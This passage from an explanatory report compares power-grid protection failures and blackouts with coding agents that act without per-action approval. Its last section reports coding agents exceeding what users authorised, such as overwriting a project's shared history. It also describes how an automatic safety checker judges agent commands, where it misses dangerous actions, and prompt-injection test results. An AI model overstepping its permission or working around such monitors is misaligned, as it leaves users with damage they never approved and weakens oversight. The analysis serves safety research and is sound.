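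These figures probably understate the human share, because human errors can be classified as equipment failures. In 2024 the West had 24 misoperations in the AC and DC categories, which count as equipment failures. WECC reviewed them and found that 10 involved wiring or connections and 5 involved relays that engineers had set or applied wrongly. If all 15 were human errors, the western human share would rise from 57% to 64%. Some of the wiring may have worn out, so the true figure is likely between the two.

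"Relay failure" is also an uncertain diagnosis, because many owners replaced the relay without finding out what was wrong with it. WECC warns owners not to blame the relay before checking its settings and logic. If the settings were at fault and an owner copies them to the new relay, the problem will come back.

### Why settings go wrong

Misoperations caused by incorrect settings in the West rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024. WECC suggests two possible reasons: utilities are installing new programmable relays that their staff don't know well, and experienced engineers are leaving. Neither explanation has much evidence yet. Every western misoperation from settings, logic or design in 2024 involved a programmable relay, but nearly all new installations use them, so this doesn't show that they are worse than older types.

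Programmable relays have many more settings to get wrong. Some of the 2024 errors involved transformer protection that compares the current going in with the current coming out. A transformer draws a harmless burst of current when it is switched on, and the relay has to distinguish this burst from a fault. Where engineers had set the threshold for this incorrectly, the relay disconnected a healthy transformer.

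The same relays also make mistakes easier to investigate, because they record what they measured. Old electromechanical relays don't, and they accounted for 6 of the West's 12 unexplained misoperations in 2024. An owner who doesn't know the cause of a misoperation can't fix it, so the relay may misoperate again.

### Faults that wait for a disturbance

A wrong relay setting, which engineers call a latent fault, can have no effect for years. Suppose a line normally carries 600 amps and can safely carry 1,200, but an engineer has set its relay to trip at 800. Nothing happens until a neighboring line fails and pushes the flow to 900 amps. The relay then disconnects a healthy line when the grid has already lost one. Sticht recounts that the Northeast blackout of 1965 began when a relay with a faulty setting tripped a line.

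The western data fit this pattern. In 2024, 78 of the 104 misoperations caused by settings, logic and design happened during a fault, but 25 of the 30 caused by relay failures happened when there was no fault. A broken relay is often discovered when it trips during normal operation, while a wrong setting is more likely to show up during a disturbance, when other equipment is already out of service.

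Backup equipment can also hide failures. If one of two relays is dead and the other clears a fault correctly, there is no misoperation to report, and the owner may believe that both relays still work. WECC therefore advises owners to check both sets of equipment after every operation, including successful ones.

Regular testing limits how long a fault can stay hidden. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year and a test every T years finds them all, then on average the device is broken for this share of the time:

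hidden failure probability ≈ λT / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault is equally likely to start at any point between tests, so it lasts half the interval on average. If a device has a 1% chance of developing a hidden fault each year, it is broken about 3% of the time when tested every six years and about 6% of the time when tested every twelve, the longer interval that NERC allows for limited-impact schemes.

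However, tests don't find every error. A technician who checks that a relay trips at 800 amps, as the engineer's instructions specify, will pass the relay in the example above. To find that error, someone has to check the instructions against the grid. The right setting can also change after the test, as new lines and power plants alter how much current flows in a fault.

Testing can also introduce faults. Workers sometimes leave a test switch open or forget to restore the normal settings. Mistakes like these, called as-left errors, caused 9 to 17 misoperations a year in the West between 2020 and 2024, and wiring mistakes were the largest group every year. If every visit has a 1% chance of leaving a fault that lasts until the next visit, the device will be broken for that reason about 1% of the time, however often workers visit. More frequent testing therefore helps only with faults that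 the workers didn't create.

### What is known about remedial action schemes

None of these rates covers remedial action schemes (RAS). NERC's misoperation standard applies to ordinary protection systems and some load-shedding equipment but excludes RAS. The owners of these schemes analyze each operation under the separate rules described earlier, and often do not share the results outside the company.

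The 1996 survey by Anderson and LeReverend covered utilities' experience with such schemes. It is three decades old and relied on utilities' reports on their own equipment, so it can't provide an error rate for the programmable schemes in service today.

The data on ordinary relays are still some guide, because a RAS uses the same kinds of relays, wiring and batteries. But its error rate could well be different. Many schemes need signals from several distant sites, so communication can fail in more places. Maintenance is a particular risk too, because a crew that closes an isolated breaker can give the controller a false picture of the grid, as the section on approval explained. NERC's ordinary misoperation count leaves out trips that workers cause on site, so applying the same rule to a RAS would omit some of the false operations its owner most needs to know about.

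A scheme's own record is rarely enough to establish how reliable it is. To be 95% confident that a scheme fails in fewer than 5% of the cases in which it is needed, an owner has to observe at least 59 operations, even if none fail, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If the grid needs the scheme once a year, that would take 59 years, and the grid would have changed many times by then. Pooling the records of many schemes would help, but only if they were similar enough to compare. For a single scheme, owners have to rely mostly on design review and testing.

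### What brought the rates down

ReliabilityFirst credits part of its improvement to peer review. Every quarter, protection engineers from its member companies read the reported misoperations and send back comments and corrections. They also present interesting cases to one another, so that other companies can check their own equipment for the same fault before it causes trouble. The reviews are limited because owners often decline to correct a report or forget to update it once they find the cause.

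Commissioning checks, which crews make before equipment enters service, deal with many wiring and as-left errors. The WECC recommendations include:

- A different person from the one who did the wiring should check it.
- Crews should measure current and voltage at the relay once the line is carrying power, which can reveal swapped or reversed connections.
- Technicians should compare the relay's settings before and after maintenance.
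- An alarm should sound in the control system while temporary test settings are active.

To prevent wrong settings, WECC recommends standard templates, review by a second engineer, and regular checks of old settings against the current grid. For the most important lines, it also recommends connecting the real relay to a simulated grid, so engineers can see how it responds to faults they can't safely create on the real grid.

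It is hard to tell how much each of these measures has helped. Utilities were replacing old equipment during the same years, and no controlled trial compared companies with and without peer review. In the southeastern United States, misoperations from human error fell by 34% in 2024 after the regional body SERC set up a task force on them, but NERC considers it too early to credit the task force. In the West, settings errors rose sharply that year despite a long-running review program. The kinds of mistakes that peer review and commissioning checks catch are better evidence for using them than the regional trends are.

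Fixing known problems would also help. In ReliabilityFirst's area, two facilities had four misoperations each in 2024 and another four had two each. If the later misoperations at each site had the same cause as the first, fully correcting that cause would have prevented 10 of the area's 133 misoperations. ReliabilityFirst blames some repeats on pressure to restore power quickly, which leads owners to put equipment back into service before they know why it tripped.

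Better data may make it easier to judge what prevents misoperations. A NERC working group planned to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, starting with incorrect settings and relay failures, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026). The group also wants utilities to report details that are now optional, though the new form might not be ready until 2028. It has also discussed research on an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. Such a tool might reduce the most common human error, but if it handled one type of relay incorrectly, it could put the same latent fault in hundreds of substations.

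## How wrong automatic actions have spread into blackouts

Most misoperations disconnect only one line or transformer. A few automatic actions have helped black out whole regions. In several of those cases, the equipment correctly followed its settings, but the settings were wrong for the state of the grid at that moment.

### August 2003: relays that mistook heavy load for a fault

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected an area with about 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The blackout spread quickly because a common type of relay can't always distinguish a short circuit from a heavily loaded line.

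An impedance relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. During a short circuit, voltage falls and current rises, so the result, called the apparent impedance, drops. It drops further when the fault is closer, which lets engineers set the relay to respond differently in three zones:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and trips after a short delay.
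- Zone 3 reaches well past the far end and waits one or two seconds. It is a backup in case the equipment protecting the next line fails.

A distant fault and a heavy load at low voltage both lower the apparent impedance only moderately. In the investigators' model, the Sammis-Star line in Ohio was carrying about 120% of its rated current before it tripped, and voltage at the Star end had fallen to 90.8% of normal. The apparent impedance was therefore 0.908 / 1.20, or about 76% of its value at rated current and normal voltage, which was low enough for zone 3 to act.

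The main events, in Eastern time, were:

- 15:05 to 15:41: Three 345 kV lines in northeast Ohio touch trees and disconnect, and their load shifts to other lines.
- 16:05:57: A zone 3 relay trips Sammis-Star, although there is no fault.
- 16:08:59 and 16:09:06: Two more 345 kV lines trip, which cuts the routes into northern Ohio from the south and west.
- 16:10:36 to 16:10:39: Lines trip across Michigan and northern Ohio. Power for Detroit and Cleveland surges the long way around Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan reaches 3,700 MW.
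- 16:13: More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are out of service.

In the five minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, another thirteen important lines disconnected in the same way. On some of them, engineers had set zone 2 relays to reach far past the line and trip without deliberate delay. The investigators found that all of these relays had operated as set.

Without these trips, the overloaded lines would have heated up and sagged until they touched something, which might have taken 20 to 30 minutes. One Ohio line carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes before it tripped. The investigators thought a delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have let people recognize the problem and disconnect some customers. People didn't get that time because the relays tripped lines that were not yet in immediate danger.

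The relays did not start the blackout, however, and people had already missed an hour in which to prevent it. Alarms had failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron. Disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have stopped the cascade. FirstEnergy did not try this and had no automatic scheme to do it when voltage fell. FirstEnergy also used an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA for the Sammis-Star line, while its neighbors and their coordinators used 1,076 MVA.

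NERC's relay-loading rules, which followed the blackout, are meant to prevent relays from tripping on load alone. A limit on current would not be enough, because these relays respond to apparent impedance, which also falls when voltage drops. Suppose an engineer sets a relay to tolerate 120% of rated current at normal voltage. The relay will then trip if apparent impedance falls below 83% of its full-load value. If voltage drops to 90.8% of normal, the same current lowers the impedance to 76% and the relay trips. The engineer therefore has to check the setting at the low voltages that occur during an emergency, when the line is most needed.

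Two other automatic actions that afternoon lacked a useful check. New Brunswick had a special protection system to disconnect generation if the province lost its 345 kV link to New England. The power surge and rising frequency triggered the system, which disconnected 380 MW although the link was still in service. In Michigan, a line reclosed automatically less than a second after it opened, when its two ends were 70 degrees out of step. The line had no relay to check for this. Reclosing with a mismatch like that can damage generators, though the investigators found no evidence that it did.

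### September 2011: a scheme the regional operators didn't know about

The relays in Ohio each protected one line, but in the blackout of September 8, 2011, a single automatic scheme separated San Diego from the grid to its north.

The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). It began with the loss of a 500 kV line between the Hassayampa and North Gila substations, though the trade magazine POWER reports that the investigators did not consider this the only cause. The grid should have been able to survive losing one line.

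According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012), power then shifted to other lines and overloaded large transformers east of Los Angeles, and more lines and generators shut down. Just before the blackout, all of the power still flowing to San Diego and to parts of Arizona and Mexico was on Path 44, a group of five 230 kV lines that run south from the area of the San Onofre nuclear plant. The overload on Path 44 triggered a separation scheme at San Onofre, which cut the connection. The separation occurred at about 15:38, followed by the loss of San Onofre's generation (NERC, 2012). San Diego and the neighboring part of Baja California lost power.

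The scheme was known as the "Safety Net", according to FERC (2012). Disconnecting overloaded lines can protect them, but here it left a large area without enough generation. According to the *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023), San Diego was importing almost half of its 4,300 MW load, and the whole affected area about a third of its 7,900 MW. Both shares exceed the 25% shortage that NERC now requires load-shedding plans to cover, so even a plan that met the standard might not have prevented the blackout.

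The presentation lists the lack of monitoring of this scheme as a critical issue. Neither WECC, then the reliability coordinator, nor the California grid operator knew that the scheme existed, so they could not study its effects and had no reason to treat its trigger as a limit on Path 44. Layton, who wrote an engineering course on the event, notes that the coordinator issued no directives during the 11 minutes. If the coordinator had known about the scheme, it might have ordered utilities to disconnect some customers around San Diego, which would have reduced the flow on Path 44.

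The review and register that PRC-012-2 now requires directly address this failure. But exposing the danger required simulating the scheme operating correctly on a day of heavy imports. The standard's test for a single malfunctioning component would have missed it, because the scheme could cause it without malfunctioning.

### February 2025: Chile's late defense plan

After a blackout across Chile on February 25, 2025, the country's grid operator commissioned a study. In 2020, engineers had designed a plan to defend the grid against extreme contingencies, and the study called the long delay in carrying it out "unjustifiable". Operators who count on an approved plan before it is in place may run the grid with less margin than they think.

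The study also considered what would have happened if renewable plants with automatic power control had cut their output in a part of the grid where frequency was rising. When a grid splits, the part that had been exporting power has a surplus, so its frequency rises, and the part that had been importing power has a shortage. Load shedding helps only on the importing side, while power plants on the exporting side need to reduce output, so a defense plan has to prepare a different automatic response for each.

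### April 2025: load shedding against the wrong problem

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The losses were 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind to result from overvoltage.

The final sequence took less than half a minute:

- 12:32:57: Generators totaling 355 MW, including wind and solar, disconnect in Granada.
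- By 12:33:17: About 2,200 MW of generation has disconnected in southern Spain. Frequency falls and voltage rises.
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts in both countries.
- 12:33:21: The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.

The figure of 2,200 MW comes from Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and the last two times come from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the expert panel's earlier factual report. When one of the plants tripped, the voltage on the nearby 400 kV grid measured 435.4 kV, almost 9% above its nominal level. The panel cautioned that the measurement might already include the effect of the trip.

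Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment. But a disconnected plant can no longer help control voltage, and the lines that carried its power become more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage further and may push the next plant to its own limit. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* describes voltage swings and oscillations, followed by widespread shutdowns of generation and then a cascade of overvoltage trips.

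Load shedding, which disconnects customers to correct a shortage of generation, began as frequency fell toward 48 Hz, two hertz below normal. Modern Power Systems reports that it could not stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage. The relays had correctly measured low frequency, but disconnecting customers does not lower voltage. It may have made the overvoltage worse, because voltage rises when less power flows through the lines.

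The grid therefore needed equipment that could lower voltage before the generators reached their limits, and a better frequency relay would not have helped. ENTSO-E lists gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power among the causes, along with oscillations, rapid reductions in output and differences in how countries regulate voltage. Changing one trip setting would not have fixed all of these.

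### Where load shedding worked

Load shedding can contain a disturbance when the main problem is a shortage of generation. On February 12, 2025, frequency fell in Costa Rica, and at 09:58 the country's automatic load-shedding scheme disconnected distribution lines at several substations. One minute after the event began, the grid was still serving about 1,634 MW. ICE (2025), the state electricity company, reported that no other part of the grid disconnected, either through its protection or as a direct result of the event.

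The scheme can act without disconnecting most customers. In another event, on July 14, 2025, it cut about 117 MW, according to ICE's report. That was less than 7% of the demand a minute earlier, which was 1,741 MW.

Load shedding had mixed results in the 2003 blackout. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces separated from the collapsing area and kept their power. The investigators attributed this to sufficient generation and fast load shedding. In western New York, about half the load stayed on.

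Load shedding failed around Cleveland. Between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50, relays disconnected about 1,750 MW of customer demand, but low-frequency protection also shut down five nearby power plants with a combined output of about 2,450 MW. The area lost more supply than demand, so the shortage grew.

Both kinds of relay responded to low frequency, the load-shedding relays to protect the grid and the generator relays to protect the generators. For the two to work together, the load-shedding relays have to disconnect enough load early enough to keep frequency above the level at which generators trip. Planners can't establish this by testing either kind alone.

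### July 2024: data centers that left together

The newest cases involve equipment that utilities don't own. On July 10, 2024, data centers in the service area of Dominion, a Virginia utility, dropped about 1,500 MW of demand after a fault on a 230 kV line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

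A lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, had failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared it within 42 milliseconds, then tried to restore the line three times from each end, as their settings required. Because the fault was still there, each attempt caused another brief voltage dip. The first attempt happened at both ends at once, so there were six dips in all:

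| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | One end makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end makes its last attempt |

During these dips, voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers have uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) to cover such dips. A battery UPS normally takes over at once and returns the load to the grid when voltage recovers. Another type uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and usually keeps the load off the grid until someone switches it back by hand.

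Some data centers also had controls that counted voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the controls moved the data center to backup power and kept it there until a person reconnected it. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The rule is reasonable for one building, because several dips in quick succession suggest that the supply is unreliable, and UPS batteries last only a short time. The utility's repeated attempts to restore the line were also reasonable, since many faults on power lines are brief. The trouble came from the combination of the two, because the utility's relays produced three dips in 16 seconds and many data centers were set to disconnect from the grid after three.

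The times in the table show that small changes could have prevented this. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a rule that required five would not have triggered. The utility could also have set its relays to delay every attempt after the first by 45 seconds, and then no minute would have contained more than two dips. But either side would have needed to know the other's settings to see the problem.

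The loss of demand raised frequency to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 107% of normal. Neither was dangerous, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise it. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator but not for a simultaneous loss of load on this scale. The data centers had separate controls, but so many responded to the same signal in the same way that they were in effect one very large customer that could disconnect within seconds.

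### A larger repeat in 2026

The problem recurred on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data center load left the grid in Dominion's area. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings.

At 07:56:09, a wire pulled loose at a 230 kV line's connection and caused a fault. Relays disconnected the line within two to three cycles, then tried to restore it several times. By 07:56:33, data centers had dropped 2,970 MW. The loss of so much load raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to leave. (The two waves add up to more than the total of about 3,800 MW, but the figures are preliminary.)

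This second wave makes the 2026 event more worrying than the one in 2024. The first group of data centers left the grid in response to the fault, and their leaving set off a second group about 37% as large. The chain ended there, but if more of the remaining data centers had been sensitive to high voltage, the second wave could have been larger and set off a third.

Automatic equipment also helped contain the event. Some capacitor banks disconnected when they detected high voltage, and operators took further action. Three banks disconnected between 07:57:40 and 07:58:14, and two reactors, which lower voltage, were in service before 08:00. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine of the 30 minutes that NERC allows, and the data centers returned within half an hour.

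PJM found no relay misoperations, so the event would slightly lower the misoperation rate. That rate doesn't measure how customers' equipment responds when a utility's protection operates.

### Rules for equipment outside the grid

NERC had already tried to deal with these events. In April, NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the earlier load losses. On May 4, it issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the load drops happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

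The alert asks planners to obtain data centers' protection settings, including what makes them switch to backup power and return to the grid, and use them in grid simulations. Planners should then look for single failures that could cause many data centers to disconnect at once. Transmission owners should test new facilities, if possible at voltages 10% above and below normal, and install recorders that show how each one behaves during a disturbance.

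Under the alert, a change to a data center's settings or a change of use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should also trigger a new review. This is stricter than PRC-012-2, which exempts set points. The stricter approach makes sense here because changing the number of dips in a counting rule could determine whether hundreds of megawatts stay connected.

But NERC can't penalize grid companies for failing to take the actions in the alert. The companies had to report on their progress by August 3, 12 days after the July event. NERC also had no direct authority over the data centers. PJM noted in August that they were not registered with NERC or subject to its standards.

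Binding rules are now closer. In July, FERC (2026) directed NERC to propose rules for registering computational loads by the end of the year, and PJM reports that the first enforceable standards were due by the same date. The draft standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

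The most directly relevant rule would set minimum requirements for "ride-through", meaning how long and through what disturbances a data center must stay connected. PJM expected the first NERC standards to omit these requirements, and NERC is likely to add them in 2027. Until then, planners may get better information about when data centers will disconnect, but no NERC standard will require them to stay connected.

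### What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | What triggered the action | What the action did | Why it caused trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 2003 | Low apparent impedance | Disconnected lines that had no fault | Heavy load at low voltage looked like a distant fault |
| San Diego, 2011 | Overload on Path 44 | Cut off an area that relied on imports | Regional operators didn't know about the scheme |
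| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | High voltage at generators | Disconnected generation | Each loss could push voltage higher |
| Virginia, 2024 | Typically three voltage dips in a minute | Moved data centers to backup power | The utility's reclosing attempts produced the dips |
| Virginia, 2026 | A line fault, then high voltage | Moved data centers to backup power | The first wave caused the voltage rise behind the second |

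In all five cases, the equipment responded to a real condition, which limits how much redundancy could have helped. Even if the Sammis-Star line had used three impedance relays and tripped only when two agreed, all three would have measured the same low impedance and the line would still have tripped.

The cases differ in how much people could have done. In 2003, operators had an hour before the relays took over, so working alarms and an agreed rating for Sammis-Star might have prevented the blackout. In 2011, operators had 11 minutes, and knowing about one scheme might have changed what they did. In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the first disconnections in the final sequence and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. In that time, only automatic equipment could have helped, and the plans for it had to be right beforehand.

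Neither of the Virginia events caused a blackout, and the data centers' controls worked as their owners wanted, keeping the computers running. The risk fell mainly on other grid users. That may make the problem harder to fix than the one in Ohio, where utilities had good reason to change relays that had helped black out their own customers. A data center owner who agrees to stay connected through more dips accepts some risk to its own equipment, mostly for others' benefit.

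## Where AI agents already act without review of each action

Many AI agents that write software already run most of their commands without anyone reviewing them first. The agents choose these commands as they work, whereas grid engineers choose every automatic action before their equipment enters service. The agents' developers have published figures on how often people approve commands and how often automatic checks fail.

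### Permission modes in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files, run commands and contact other systems from a programmer's computer. Its permission mode determines what it may do without asking. OpenAI's Codex has counterparts to at least two of these modes.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What can stop a dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file | The user |
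| Allow listed commands | Also any command that matches a rule the user has written | The user, for commands not on the list |
| Let an automatic checker decide ("auto mode", or "Auto-review" in Codex) | Whatever the checker passes | Mainly a separate check by an AI model |
| Ask nothing ("bypass permissions", or "Full Access" in Codex) | Everything | The agent's own training, and any limits outside the agent |

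Users can also run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its tools from anything they could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action unless the user chose otherwise. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, as it had announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise customers still had to opt in then. Users who had never changed the setting got a notice and went from approving each action (in the loop) to supervising (on the loop).

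By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had already written at least one rule of their own that let shell commands run without a prompt. These rules are often much broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets the agent run a Python program that deletes files, sends data or starts any other program. Anthropic found that 43% had rules of this kind and another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

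Few of these users had set an envelope in the sense used here. They had given permission without attaching conditions or amounts to it.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

One reason agents act without review of each action is the number of actions they take. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite a Codex run that lasted 25 hours and Claude Code projects that lasted several days. Suppose an agent takes an action every 30 seconds for 25 hours, and a person needs 10 seconds to read each one. The person would have to read 3,000 actions, which would take more than eight hours in total, in 10-second pieces spread across the whole run.

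Very little of the work coding agents do is urgent. When frequency falls on a power grid, there is about a second to act before serious problems begin, but a coding agent can usually wait for approval without causing harm. Load shedding is automated because humans can't respond in time, and that reason doesn't justify removing approval from most coding work. People remove it because waiting slows the work. Since most coding work can wait, they can still require approval for the few actions that matter most, which grid engineers can't do.

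Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to the August post. These rates suggest that most prompts get little attention, but they don't prove it, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

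An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic ran the same commands past its automatic checker. The company published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

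| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the checker alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the checker, so the commands the checker missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

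Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of it. Giving reviewers more breaks would not fix the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose from a mistake, so programmers may be more careful with their own code. In addition, Anthropic sells the product that did well in the comparison. Still, ordinary users would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as these testers did to match the checker.

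Older research suggests that trust is another cause. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices stop monitoring a system that is usually right, and that training and instructions do little to prevent this. People were more vigilant when the system's reliability varied. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, also cited by Ghanem, participants with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to think it was secure. People may therefore review an agent less carefully after it improves from one error in a hundred commands to one in a thousand.

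Ghanem hypothesizes that auditing a sample of actions afterwards catches more dangerous actions than asking people to approve every one. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Anthropic's experiment compared approval only with an automatic checker. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the sample size. An auditor who examines 10% of actions and recognizes 90% of the dangerous ones among them would catch 9% of all dangerous actions, which is more than the 5% testers caught late in a session but less than the 13.6% they caught overall. The auditor would have to examine about 15% of actions to match the overall figure, and would find the damage only after it had happened.

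### How the automatic checker works

In auto mode, an action goes through up to three steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that match the user's own rules, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
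3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block it. This covers shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action. It removed the contents because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. When the company tried including both, the classifier performed worse on real cases of agents overstepping their instructions.

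A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same material and may clear it. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
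| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Relay engineers face the same trade-off. Blocking a harmless action corresponds to a false operation, and allowing a dangerous one corresponds to a missed operation. Because the second stage can only clear actions, it makes false operations about 21 times rarer but missed operations more common.

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover.

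An envelope would have settled this beforehand, for instance by forbidding the agent to overwrite any shared history. The classifier instead has to infer the limits of the user's permission from the conversation, and the user may never have thought about those limits. Auto mode does prohibit some actions outright, such as sending secrets outside the organization, and the user can't waive these prohibitions without leaving the mode. But a model still has to recognize when a command falls under one of them.

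False blocks do little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the job. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier would correctly block about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. If each block stopped the work until a person responded, users would again be clicking through prompts that are mostly false alarms. The program therefore asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the program ends instead.

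### What later tests add

Anthropic has since strengthened the checker with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improved checker also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples. The 7% can't be compared directly with the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to beat the checker, while the earlier cases came from agents that were trying to help.

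Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

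A third test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models with no checker, so there were almost no successful attacks for the checker to prevent. In Codex, the checker's counterpart, Auto-review, reduced the success rate by about 70%, from 19.03% with Full Access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and both companies have since released newer models.

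Even with these results, Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended using the feature in isolated environments, since the classifier may lack the information about a company's systems needed to identify a risk. That advice seems right, because a checker that misses one dangerous action in ten, though much better than a person who misses nearly nine, is still a poor last defense for a database that nobody can restore.

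### Cyber defence: playbooks and systems that choose

There is a stronger case for letting security software act without approval, because an attacker can copy records within seconds. Most of it follows playbooks, which are fixed rules of the form "if this happens, do that". A playbook might block an address after 100 failed logins in a minute. As in a remedial action scheme, someone chose both the trigger and the response beforehand.

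Yazdinejad and colleagues reserve the term "agentic" for defences that assess the situation and choose among several permitted responses without asking anyone. Such a system might isolate a server, reroute its traffic or feed the attacker false data. They describe three levels of development: fixed playbooks, systems that adapt their responses within tight constraints, and systems that choose their responses independently. In July 2026 they called the third level "largely conceptual or early stage" and said most critical infrastructure still relied on predefined rules and human oversight.

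There is little newer evidence that would overturn this judgment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on AI agents published up to the end of August. They did not study cyber defence specifically, but across the fields they covered, the evidence that agents can act through a growing range of software and equipment was much better than the evidence that anyone can reliably authorize, verify or reverse what the agents do. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof that a person has effective control.

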